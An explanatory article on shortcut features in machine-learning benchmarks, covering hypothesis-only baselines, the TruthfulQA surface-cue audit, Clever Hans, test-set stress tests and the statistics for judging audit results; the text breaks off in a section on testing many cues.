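# Shortcut features in benchmarks: how to test whether labels can be recovered without the intended signal

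## What is a shortcut feature?

The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether a language model can pick the true answer to a question over a common falsehood. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple statistical model to sort these answers into true and false without showing it the questions. The model used six surface properties of the answers, such as their length and how often words like "not" occur, and got 68.9% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

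Properties like these are shortcut features, which predict the correct answers in a dataset without carrying the information that the benchmark's designers want a solver to use. If a dataset contains one, a high score may not show the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers make and use datasets, warned that reports of "super-human" language understanding might rest on such cues.

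A dataset is a collection of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a sentence or an X-ray, with a label, which is the output the dataset's makers count as correct. A feature is any measurable property of an input, such as the number of words in a sentence or the brightness of one pixel. A classifier is any rule that takes an input and returns a label. The intended signal is the information the makers want a classifier to use, which in TruthfulQA is whether the answer is true.

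Paullada and colleagues note that a task has two definitions. One describes in words how the output relates to the input ("the output is a transcript of the speech in the recording"), and the other is the list of input–label pairs in the dataset. A machine is given only the list, and a shortcut feature lets it match the labels in that list without doing the task described in words.

### Four kinds of decision rule

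The most influential account of the problem comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their toy example is a set of images that each show a white star or a white moon. In the training images, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The rules that a classifier might follow form nested sets, each inside the one before:

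1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Say star if the image contains a white pixel" fails at once, because every image contains one.
2. Rules that fit the training images. Some of these work on nothing else, such as a rule that memorises each picture and its label. This is overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on new images of the same kind. Judging by shape works, but so does judging by location, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
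4. The intended rule, which is to judge by shape. It still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third set and not to the fourth.

Researchers usually check a classifier by splitting one pool of examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The random split makes the two parts statistically alike ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Testing on unseen examples exposes memorisation, but the split also preserves every regularity in the pool, including accidental ones, in both parts. In the star-and-moon images, the shape rule and the location rule give the same answer on every test image, so they get the same score, and adding more test images from the same pool won't distinguish them.

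Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network on these images. It did well on a test set that matched the training data, but fell to random guessing when they moved the stars and moons to other places. The second test set is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data. Such a test rules out only the shortcuts whose correlation with the label it breaks. Moving the objects makes the location rule fail, but a rule based on counting pixels would still work unless the objects' sizes were varied too.

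Nothing in the training images identified shape as the intended rule. The network could use location because it was fully connected, meaning that it had a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere, so it could not have used location in this way. Humans chose shape as the intended rule, which is why people can dispute whether a given cue is a shortcut at all.

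### In the data, in the model, in the result

The term "shortcut" often refers to three different things: a cue in the data, a model's use of that cue, and the errors that follow when the cue no longer predicts the label.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines shortcuts and spurious correlations. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The term "shortcut feature" describes the data, while "shortcut reliance" is the degree to which a model's answers depend on such a feature.

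The survey's running example is a set of photographs that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. This correlation is world-induced, meaning it would appear in any fair sample of bird photographs, so collecting more would not remove it. If one photographer had taken and signed all the waterbird pictures, the signature would also predict the label. The survey calls this kind of correlation sampling-induced because it comes only from how the data was collected, and a second, independent collection would probably lack it. Which feature counts as spurious depends on the stated task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

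Relying on a shortcut feature does no visible harm while the feature stays correlated with the label. To test what happens when the correlation breaks, Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs of answers about the kinds of misconception that TruthfulQA covers. They gave each false answer the surface cues of a true one (an opening negation, hedging, greater length) and wrote each true answer as a bare assertion. These pairs are conflict examples, because the shortcut feature and the intended signal favor opposite answers. Their six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, got none of the 131 right. On another 131 pairs, which were not written to fit or oppose the cues, the same classifier scored 59.5%. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the classifier had a weak but real ability to distinguish true answers from false ones.

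Each of the three requires separate evidence. The 68.9% on TruthfulQA shows that the cues exist, but it does not show that any particular language model uses them, because a model may get the same answers right by knowing the facts.

### Biased training data and exploitable tests

A model can learn the wrong rule from a shortcut feature in its training data. If the test set contains a shortcut feature, it can inflate the score of a model that follows the wrong rule, even if the model learned that rule elsewhere. When the data is split at random, the shortcut appears in both sets, so the test doesn't reveal that the model learned the wrong rule. Large language models learn mostly from general text and may never have trained on the benchmark used to grade them. For these models, a shortcut in the test set is still a weakness in the measurement, but a given model may or may not benefit from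 it.

Namjoo and colleagues describe two ways that surface cues could raise a benchmark score without improving the ability being tested. A developer might exploit the cues on purpose to climb a leaderboard, or might train on the benchmark in good faith and not notice that only the score had improved. They tested the effect of training on such cues with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text). The language model itself does not change. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs, scored 63.4% on the ordinary new pairs but 26.7% on the conflict examples, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained it on 476 pairs chosen so that the surface cues nearly cancelled out, it scored 61.1% and 45.0%. Random selections of 476 pairs gave no such gain, so the smaller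 amount of data was not the reason. A probe on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored about the same on the conflict examples before and after the change (58.8% and 57.3%), which suggests that the same biased data does not affect every model equally.

### How researchers measure a classifier

The six-feature classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *s*, and converts *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the constant is −0.5 and each negation word adds 1, an answer with no negations gets a 38% probability of being true, and an answer with two gets 82%.

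Cross-validation tests a classifier on every example without testing it on anything it trained on. With 100 examples, a researcher might form five groups of 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. Grouped cross-validation keeps related examples in the same group. Namjoo and colleagues kept the two answers to each question together, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other.

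Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right, and it means little unless compared with the score of a rule that ignores the input. If half the labels are positive, a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%, but if only 10 of 100 are positive, always answering "negative" scores 90%. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier had high accuracy on two other benchmarks, SelfCheckGPT and OpenBookQA, but always choosing the more common label would have scored about the same.

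Suppose that another classifier looks at those same 100 examples and flags 20 as positive, and that 8 of the 20 really are. Its accuracy is 86%, which is worse than the empty rule's, although it has found most of the positives. Two other measures give it credit:

- Balanced accuracy takes the share correct within each class and averages the two. Here that is 8 of 10 positives and 78 of 90 negatives, or 83%. The empty rule gets 50%.
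- F1 combines precision (8 of the 20 flags were right, 0.4) with recall (it found 8 of the 10 positives, 0.8) by taking their harmonic mean, 0.53. F1 has no fixed chance level. Calling everything positive earns 0.18 on this dataset and 0.67 on one with equal classes, so an F1 of 0.67 may mean nothing at all.

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so it depends on the classifier's scores rather than its yes-or-no verdicts. If two true answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Namjoo and colleagues made AUC their main measure because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of classes. On TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.715.

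### Clever Hans, the rats and the tanks

Psychologists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with numbers printed on cards. Hans gave the correct answer in 98% of 42 responses when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head as the taps reached the right number.

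Some controls in Pfungst's report failed because the horse, Hans, could still have picked up cues from someone who knew the answer. Von Osten first supplied blinders that were too small, and in over a third of those trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. Hans got 72% of these doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as though Hans needed no visual cue. In a calendar test, Hans named 4 of 14 weekdays correctly for a questioner who did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four.

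Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that learned a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which rats see poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The evidence is weaker than for Hans, since it rests on a conversation with Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in machine learning, nobody should credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They accept that neural networks may be able to acquire such abilities, but they distinguish a good score on a dataset from the ability behind it.

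The best-known example in AI is probably false. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it worked until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions and finds that they differ in almost every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or the way a lab had developed the film. None leads back to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, called the story a legend when they printed it in 1992. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year, without calling it a legend.

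Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but their published paper mentions no such failure, and their image processing appears to have removed overall brightness. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank detection about fifty years earlier and suggesting afterwards that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. The best guess in the essay is that retellings turned his suggestion into a finding.

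The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger, since modern image classifiers usually train on pictures from many sources, with the brightness varied at random. This is a fair point about brightness, but it is less reassuring about cues that nobody has thought to vary. Geirhos and colleagues cite a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

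## How is a benchmark tested for shortcuts?

A researcher tests a benchmark for shortcuts by trying to predict its labels without the information that should determine them. This test is called a shortcut audit, and the audit classifier is the deliberately limited model or rule that makes the predictions. If the audit classifier does better than guessing, the dataset contains some cue other than the intended signal.

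Researchers used this kind of test before it had a name. A 2015 benchmark of questions about pictures was published with results that included a model given only the questions. The best-known early audits date from 2018, when two research groups tested natural language inference datasets.

### Hypotheses without premises

In natural language inference, a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

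The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, or SNLI, contains about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers captions of photographs from the website Flickr and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. One caption read "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Its three hypotheses were, in essence:

- Entailment: the dock has three or more people on it.
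- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- Contradiction: she does not accept any payment for them.

Each label in SNLI describes the relation between two sentences, so anyone who sees only one of them, the hypothesis, should do no better than chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, a simple text classifier that uses a sentence's words and pairs of adjacent words but otherwise ignores word order. Trained on the hypotheses alone, it labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment with a neural network that processes the words in order, and it scored 69.0%. The small difference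 between the two results suggests that most of the shortcut was in the choice of words.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers relied on a few quick methods to get through the job:

- For an entailment, they swapped specific words for general ones ("dog" for "animal", "guitar" for "instrument") or exact numbers for "some" and "at least".
- For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible detail that the caption did not mention, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose ("to help provide for her family").
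- For a contradiction, they negated something or described people as asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity. The word "cat" also pointed to a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

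Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

To find the telltale words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word came with each label:

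p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word that carries no information about the label would score about one-third for each of SNLI's three labels. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the counted hypotheses, always in a contradiction, so it scored 1 for that label. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times and scored 0.88 for contradiction, and "tall" scored 0.93 for neutral. None of these words is common in a dataset of this size. The audit classifiers did well by combining many small cues, so deleting a few words from SNLI would not have removed the shortcut.

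Poliak and colleagues tested the hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. It clearly beat the most-common-label rule on six and did no better on the other four. The largest relative gains over the rule were on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written from scratch. MultiNLI draws its premises from many kinds of text, including fiction and telephone speech. This variety seems to have weakened the shortcut, but fastText still scored 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the most common label would have scored about 35%.

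Besides individual words, grammatical errors could be a cue to the label. To make the FN+ dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements left some sentences ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

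Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which it got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time, all trained on both premises and hypotheses, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because hypotheses without the usual telltale words may also be harder for someone who reasons correctly from the premise.

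Later dataset builders also ran this check. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a harder inference benchmark built in three rounds, reports hypothesis-only scores alongside its main results. In the second round, a model trained on the benchmark's own data scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper attributes the small gap to the examples being too hard for the full model to gain anything from the premise. Both scores are within ten points of the one in three expected from guessing, so the near-tie doesn't prove that the full model was using a shortcut. An audit therefore compares its classifier with guessing as well as with a model that gets the whole input.

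Having language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers did not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test examples and 88% of examples with hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had apparently used the same giveaways as the crowd workers, and more consistently.

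### The steps of an audit

These experiments follow a procedure that works for most benchmarks:

1. State the intended signal. In SNLI it is the relation between the two sentences. In a benchmark of questions about pictures, it is what the picture shows.
2. Choose an input that cannot carry that signal. The auditor can leave out part of each example, such as the premise or the picture, which makes the audit classifier a partial-input baseline. Alternatively, the auditor can reduce a text to a few features, such as its length.
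3. Train the audit classifier on some of the examples and test it on the rest, using grouped cross-validation to keep related examples together.
4. Compare its score with that of a rule that ignores the input.
5. If the classifier beats that rule, find out which cues it used.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) is about tests of "guards", programs that block dangerous actions by AI agents. It splits each example *x* into a suspected cue *z* and everything else needed to judge the case, *s*, so that *x* = (*s*, *z*). The audit classifier computes a score *r*(*z*) without access to *s*, so if *r*(*z*) predicts the label *y*, the information must have come through *z*. In a test of a guard, *z* might be the length of the agent's sequence of actions. The same notation fits SNLI, where *z* is the hypothesis and *s* is the premise. The calculation works whether or not *z*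 is relevant to the task, so a person still has to judge its relevance.

The second step needs the most care, because leaving out part of the input does not always remove the intended signal. Removing the premise from an entailment task does, since nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen. But one of TruthfulQA's correct answers is "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", and both a reader and a large language model can tell that this is true without the question. A model that picked out the true answers without the questions might therefore just be using its knowledge of the facts. Audit classifiers are deliberately weak to rule this out. A classifier restricted to counts of words or negations can't use facts about watermelon seeds, so it has to succeed in some other way.

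How a benchmark was built often suggests which cues to test. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audits benchmarks that test whether AI models can judge safety from the situation in a picture. In one of them, MSSBench, the safe pictures came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones came from the web. A classifier could therefore predict the label from the image metadata without using the scene.

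For the last step, the simplest method is to count words, as Poliak and colleagues did. A more general method is ablation, which means removing a feature, retraining the classifier and measuring how much worse it does. When the input is long, the auditor can also train a separate classifier on each part. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) does this for the logs of AI agents that call software tools. It compares the score for each tool's results with chance, with the scores for the other tools and with the score for the whole log. It then lists the fragments of text that best separate the labels.

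Cues are harder to find when the audit classifier is a large neural network. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), researchers addressed this by training a second, much simpler classifier to predict which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only network more than 70% confident. Given only the individual words and the negations, the simpler classifier was right more than 78% of the time. The network's strongest cues for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", much like those researchers had found in SNLI eight years earlier.

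### Six features of TruthfulQA's answers

The audit of TruthfulQA by Namjoo and colleagues shows the whole procedure on a small scale. The audit classifier sees only six numbers for each answer. One TruthfulQA question asks for the largest animal in Loch Ness. The true answer is "The largest animal in Loch Ness is probably the European eel", and the false one is "The Loch Ness monster". Their features are:

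| Feature | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | no | no |
| Number of negation words | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging words ("probably", "may") as a share of all words | 1/11 | 0/4 |
| Number of words | 11 | 4 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 10/11 | 4/4 |

Namjoo and colleagues put the six features of all 1,580 answers on a common scale before they trained the logistic regression. In cross-validation with the 790 pairs split into five groups, the model reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715.

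Most of that came from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Ablation confirms its importance, but also shows how the method can mislead:

| Features removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Opens with a negation | 0.714 |
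| Number of negation words | 0.641 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 0.707 |

An opening negation helps predict the label, but the second row does not show this because an answer that opens with "No" also has a higher negation count, which makes up for the missing feature. Once the count is removed, removing the opening feature as well lowers the AUC from 0.641 to 0.592. Removing only one feature at a time can therefore hide the importance of overlapping cues, so an auditor should also remove related features together. The four remaining features still do better than chance, so negation is not the only cue.

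To check whether their list of negation words was too short, Namjoo and colleagues also added 13 more, including "without", "hardly" and "unable", but the AUC barely changed. They caution against overinterpreting the role of negation, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and "no" is often a sensible reply. They argue that the form of the answers in a general test of truthfulness still shouldn't reveal so much.

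They then ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Telling true answers from common falsehoods | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.588 |
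| SelfCheckGPT | Spotting made-up statements | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against evidence | 0.578 |
| Adversarial NLI | Natural language inference | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Checking claims against evidence | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |
| RTE | Natural language inference | 0.500 |

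HaluEval QA is close to useless for testing whether a system can detect made-up answers, unless the evaluator controls for length. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so a system could do very well by calling the long answers false. When Namjoo and colleagues removed three of the six features, word count and the two others that describe word length and repetition, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.544. HaluBench has the same flaw because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and on those examples the six features reach an AUC of 0.971.

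In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, while all six features together give 0.821, so equalizing text lengths would leave other cues in place.

The low scores at the bottom of the table are much weaker evidence, because Namjoo and colleagues chose the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and a benchmark can have shortcuts that these features do not measure. For example, SNLI's AUC here is only 0.591, although a fastText classifier had already predicted the labels of two-thirds of the dataset correctly from the hypotheses alone. "Sleeping", "outdoors" and "cat" are strong cues in SNLI, but none of them is a negation or a hedge, and the six features don't distinguish them from other words of the same length.

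### Training on the test set

Many newer benchmarks ask questions about pictures or videos. The usual check is a "blind" test, in which a model answers the questions without seeing them. This measures how many questions the model can already answer blind, but not how many it could answer after learning patterns in the benchmark itself, such as a correct answer that comes up too often.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers audit their own benchmarks for those patterns before release. The title is deliberately provocative, since training on test questions is normally cheating. Their Test-set Stress-Test removes the pictures or videos and cross-validates a text-only language model on the remaining questions, answer options and correct answers. The designers divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds,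 and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model for each round.

Each question *x* then gets a bias score, *s*(*x*). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score gives partial credit for coming close. The benchmark's overall score is the average of *s*(*x*) over all the questions.

A model may get a high bias score because it learned a pattern from the other four folds or because it could already answer correctly before fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues therefore also score the same model before any fine-tuning and subtract that score. For example, if a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 after fine-tuning, it learned most of this from the test set if the probability was 0.3 before, but very little if it was 0.85.

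Their main audit classifier was Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. These are its scores without any pictures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting and spatial relations in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
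| VideoMME | Understanding of videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Expert knowledge in many academic subjects | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have the largest gains, and both use questions generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one.

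MMMU has a different weakness. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing from training on the test set. Its gain was −0.7 points when Brown and colleagues averaged probabilities and a still small 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. They conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from general knowledge.

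Fine-tuning can reveal a difference between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to chance, so both benchmarks would have passed a blind test. After fine-tuning, the model's score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

Honest developers do not train models on the test answers, so Brown and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use the test set for training. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes both video and text, on these questions and their videos. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose from 25.9% to 44.7% when it was tested without video, and from 36.7% to 57.1% when it was tested with video.

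The model gained 18.8 points without the video and 20.4 points with it. A developer who saw only the second result might have announced a large improvement in spatial reasoning. The new training questions came from the same templates and the same kinds of room as the test, so their answers had the same patterns. The experiment shows that a model can learn VSI-Bench's shortcuts from legitimate training data, and that a higher score on the benchmark is weak evidence of better vision. It does not prove that the model ignored the video when it had one.

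### What simple features and fine-tuned models can each find

Brown and colleagues also ran their test with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples with a series of simple tests, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. The researchers designed the forest's features for each type of question. The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most frequent kind of answer, and 56.1% on CV-Bench, compared with 41.8% for guessing.

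The random forest's advantage is that it shows where a shortcut comes from. Some VSI-Bench questions ask for the length of an object's longest side. The forest scored 61.4% on these, and nearly all of its success came from one feature, the average size of that type of object in the training folds. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so "about 90" is nearly always a good answer. The average helps much less for ceiling lights, which have a mean of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A designer can then drop the dishwasher questions or find dishwashers of more varied sizes.

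An auditor who designs features by hand can build the answer into them by mistake. For example, a feature might record how often a question's correct answer was also correct in the training folds. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, which is what the classifier is trying to predict. Brown and colleagues found several such features among their own and left them out of their results. To check for this problem, they suggest shuffling the labels of the held-out questions and confirming that no feature values change.

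A fine-tuned language model needs no list of features, so it can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned language model chose between TruthfulQA answers without seeing the question and was right 83% of the time, compared with the 68.9% from six features. It is unclear whether the model gained the extra 14 points by finding more shortcuts or by recognising more true statements.

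Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning only partly solves this problem, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how to present its answers. On CV-Bench, the original Qwen2-7B often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave such replies the credit a random guess would earn. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4, and the extra 5.3 points would have had nothing to do with shortcuts in the questions.

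The two kinds of classifier also flag different sets of questions. Brown and colleagues used each to choose VSI-Bench questions for removal, 200 with the language model and 1,000 with the random forest, and only 68 questions were on both lists. This may be partly because they ranked the language model's questions by the gain from fine-tuning and the forest's by the plain bias score. But the ranking also depended on which language model they used, since only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same when they replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B. The benchmark's overall score is therefore more dependable than the bias score of any one question, which a designer should treat as a reason to inspect the question, not as proof that it is flawed.

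Both audits take little computation. The random forest trains in seconds on an ordinary CPU, and the language model takes about 36 minutes on one high-end GPU to work through VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

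## How strong must a result be before it counts?

Suppose an audit classifier gets 58% of a benchmark's items right without the intended signal, where guessing would get 50%. The extra eight points could come from a shortcut feature, but luck, duplicated items or a badly chosen metric could also produce them.

### Luck and sample size

A guess on a balanced two-way item has a 50% chance of being right. Over *n* items, the share of correct guesses has a standard error (its typical distance from 50%) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). With 100 items this is 5 points, so a score of 58% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. With 1,000 items the standard error is 1.6 points, so 58% is five standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well less than once in a million tries.

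Cross-validation does not remove this error. Varoquaux (2017, *Cross-validation failure*) warned brain-imaging researchers that a cross-validated score from 100 samples has error bars of about ±10 points. He also found that the spread of scores between folds badly understates the error. The folds share most of their training data and come from the same sample, so their scores can agree closely even when all of them are wrong.

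In the TruthfulQA audit, Namjoo and colleagues divided the question pairs into folds in ten different ways, and the AUC had a standard deviation of at most 0.003. When they resampled the pairs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.688 to 0.738. The standard deviation measures how much the result depends on the split, while the confidence interval estimates how much it would change with a different set of similar questions.

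A small sample can also hide a shortcut. The six surface features had an AUC of 0.500 on RTE, but that audit used only 277 texts, and its interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571. RTE could therefore contain a cue as strong as the one in Adversarial NLI, where the AUC was 0.559.

### Related and duplicated items

The square-root formula assumes the items are independent. Suppose 1,000 items are 100 questions in ten near-identical wordings each. A classifier will tend to get all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, so the standard error is close to 5 points, not the 1.6 that the formula gives. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each group of related items as one unit. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models' scores, credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with the finding that clustered errors can be more than three times the size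 of the usual ones.

Related items distort the result more when they are on both sides of a split. Suppose a benchmark has random binary labels and no shortcut, but every item appears twice. With five random folds, about 80% of the test items have a twin in the training data. A classifier that memorises its training data gets those right and guesses on the rest, so it scores about 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

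Related items can also make the audit score too low. The two answers to a TruthfulQA question often share topic words but have opposite labels, so a classifier that saw "Loch Ness" in a true answer during training might call the false answer true. Grouped cross-validation prevents both errors, as long as the auditor has found the related items.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole audit would do if there were nothing to find. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined the standard version for classifiers:

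1. Run the audit and record its score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, which breaks any link between features and labels.
3. Train and test a new classifier on the shuffled data, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *m* times, and count the number of shuffles, *b*, that score at least as high as the real data.
5. Calculate *p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

This p-value estimates how often a score at least as high would occur if the features were unrelated to the labels. Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without the added 1, an auditor whose 1,000 shuffles never matched the real score would report a probability of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that mistakes like this often made published p-values in genomics too low by about 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of shuffles.

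The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. Shuffling TruthfulQA's labels freely would create pairs with two true answers, so Namjoo and colleagues randomly chose whether to swap the two labels within each pair. Over 10,000 shuffles, the AUC averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017. No shuffle reached the 0.715 scored with the real labels, so the p-value was 1/10,001, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

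Even a perfect classifier may fail a significance test if there are few independent groups. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes a test that shuffles labels between whole groups of examples, and notes that with *M* possible labellings the p-value cannot fall below 1/*M*. Four pairs of groups allow 2⁴ = 16 ways of swapping labels within pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. Adding thousands of examples to the same eight groups would not lower this limit.

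A weak cue can have a low p-value. On PIQA, the six features had a p-value of 0.021, below the usual 5% threshold, but their AUC was 0.509 and their accuracy was 50.2%. A cue that weak could hardly affect conclusions about a model. An audit report should therefore give the effect size and its confidence interval as well as the p-value.

### Testing many cues

At the 5% significance level, a useless cue has a 5% chance of passing the test. An auditor who tests 20 independent useless cues therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

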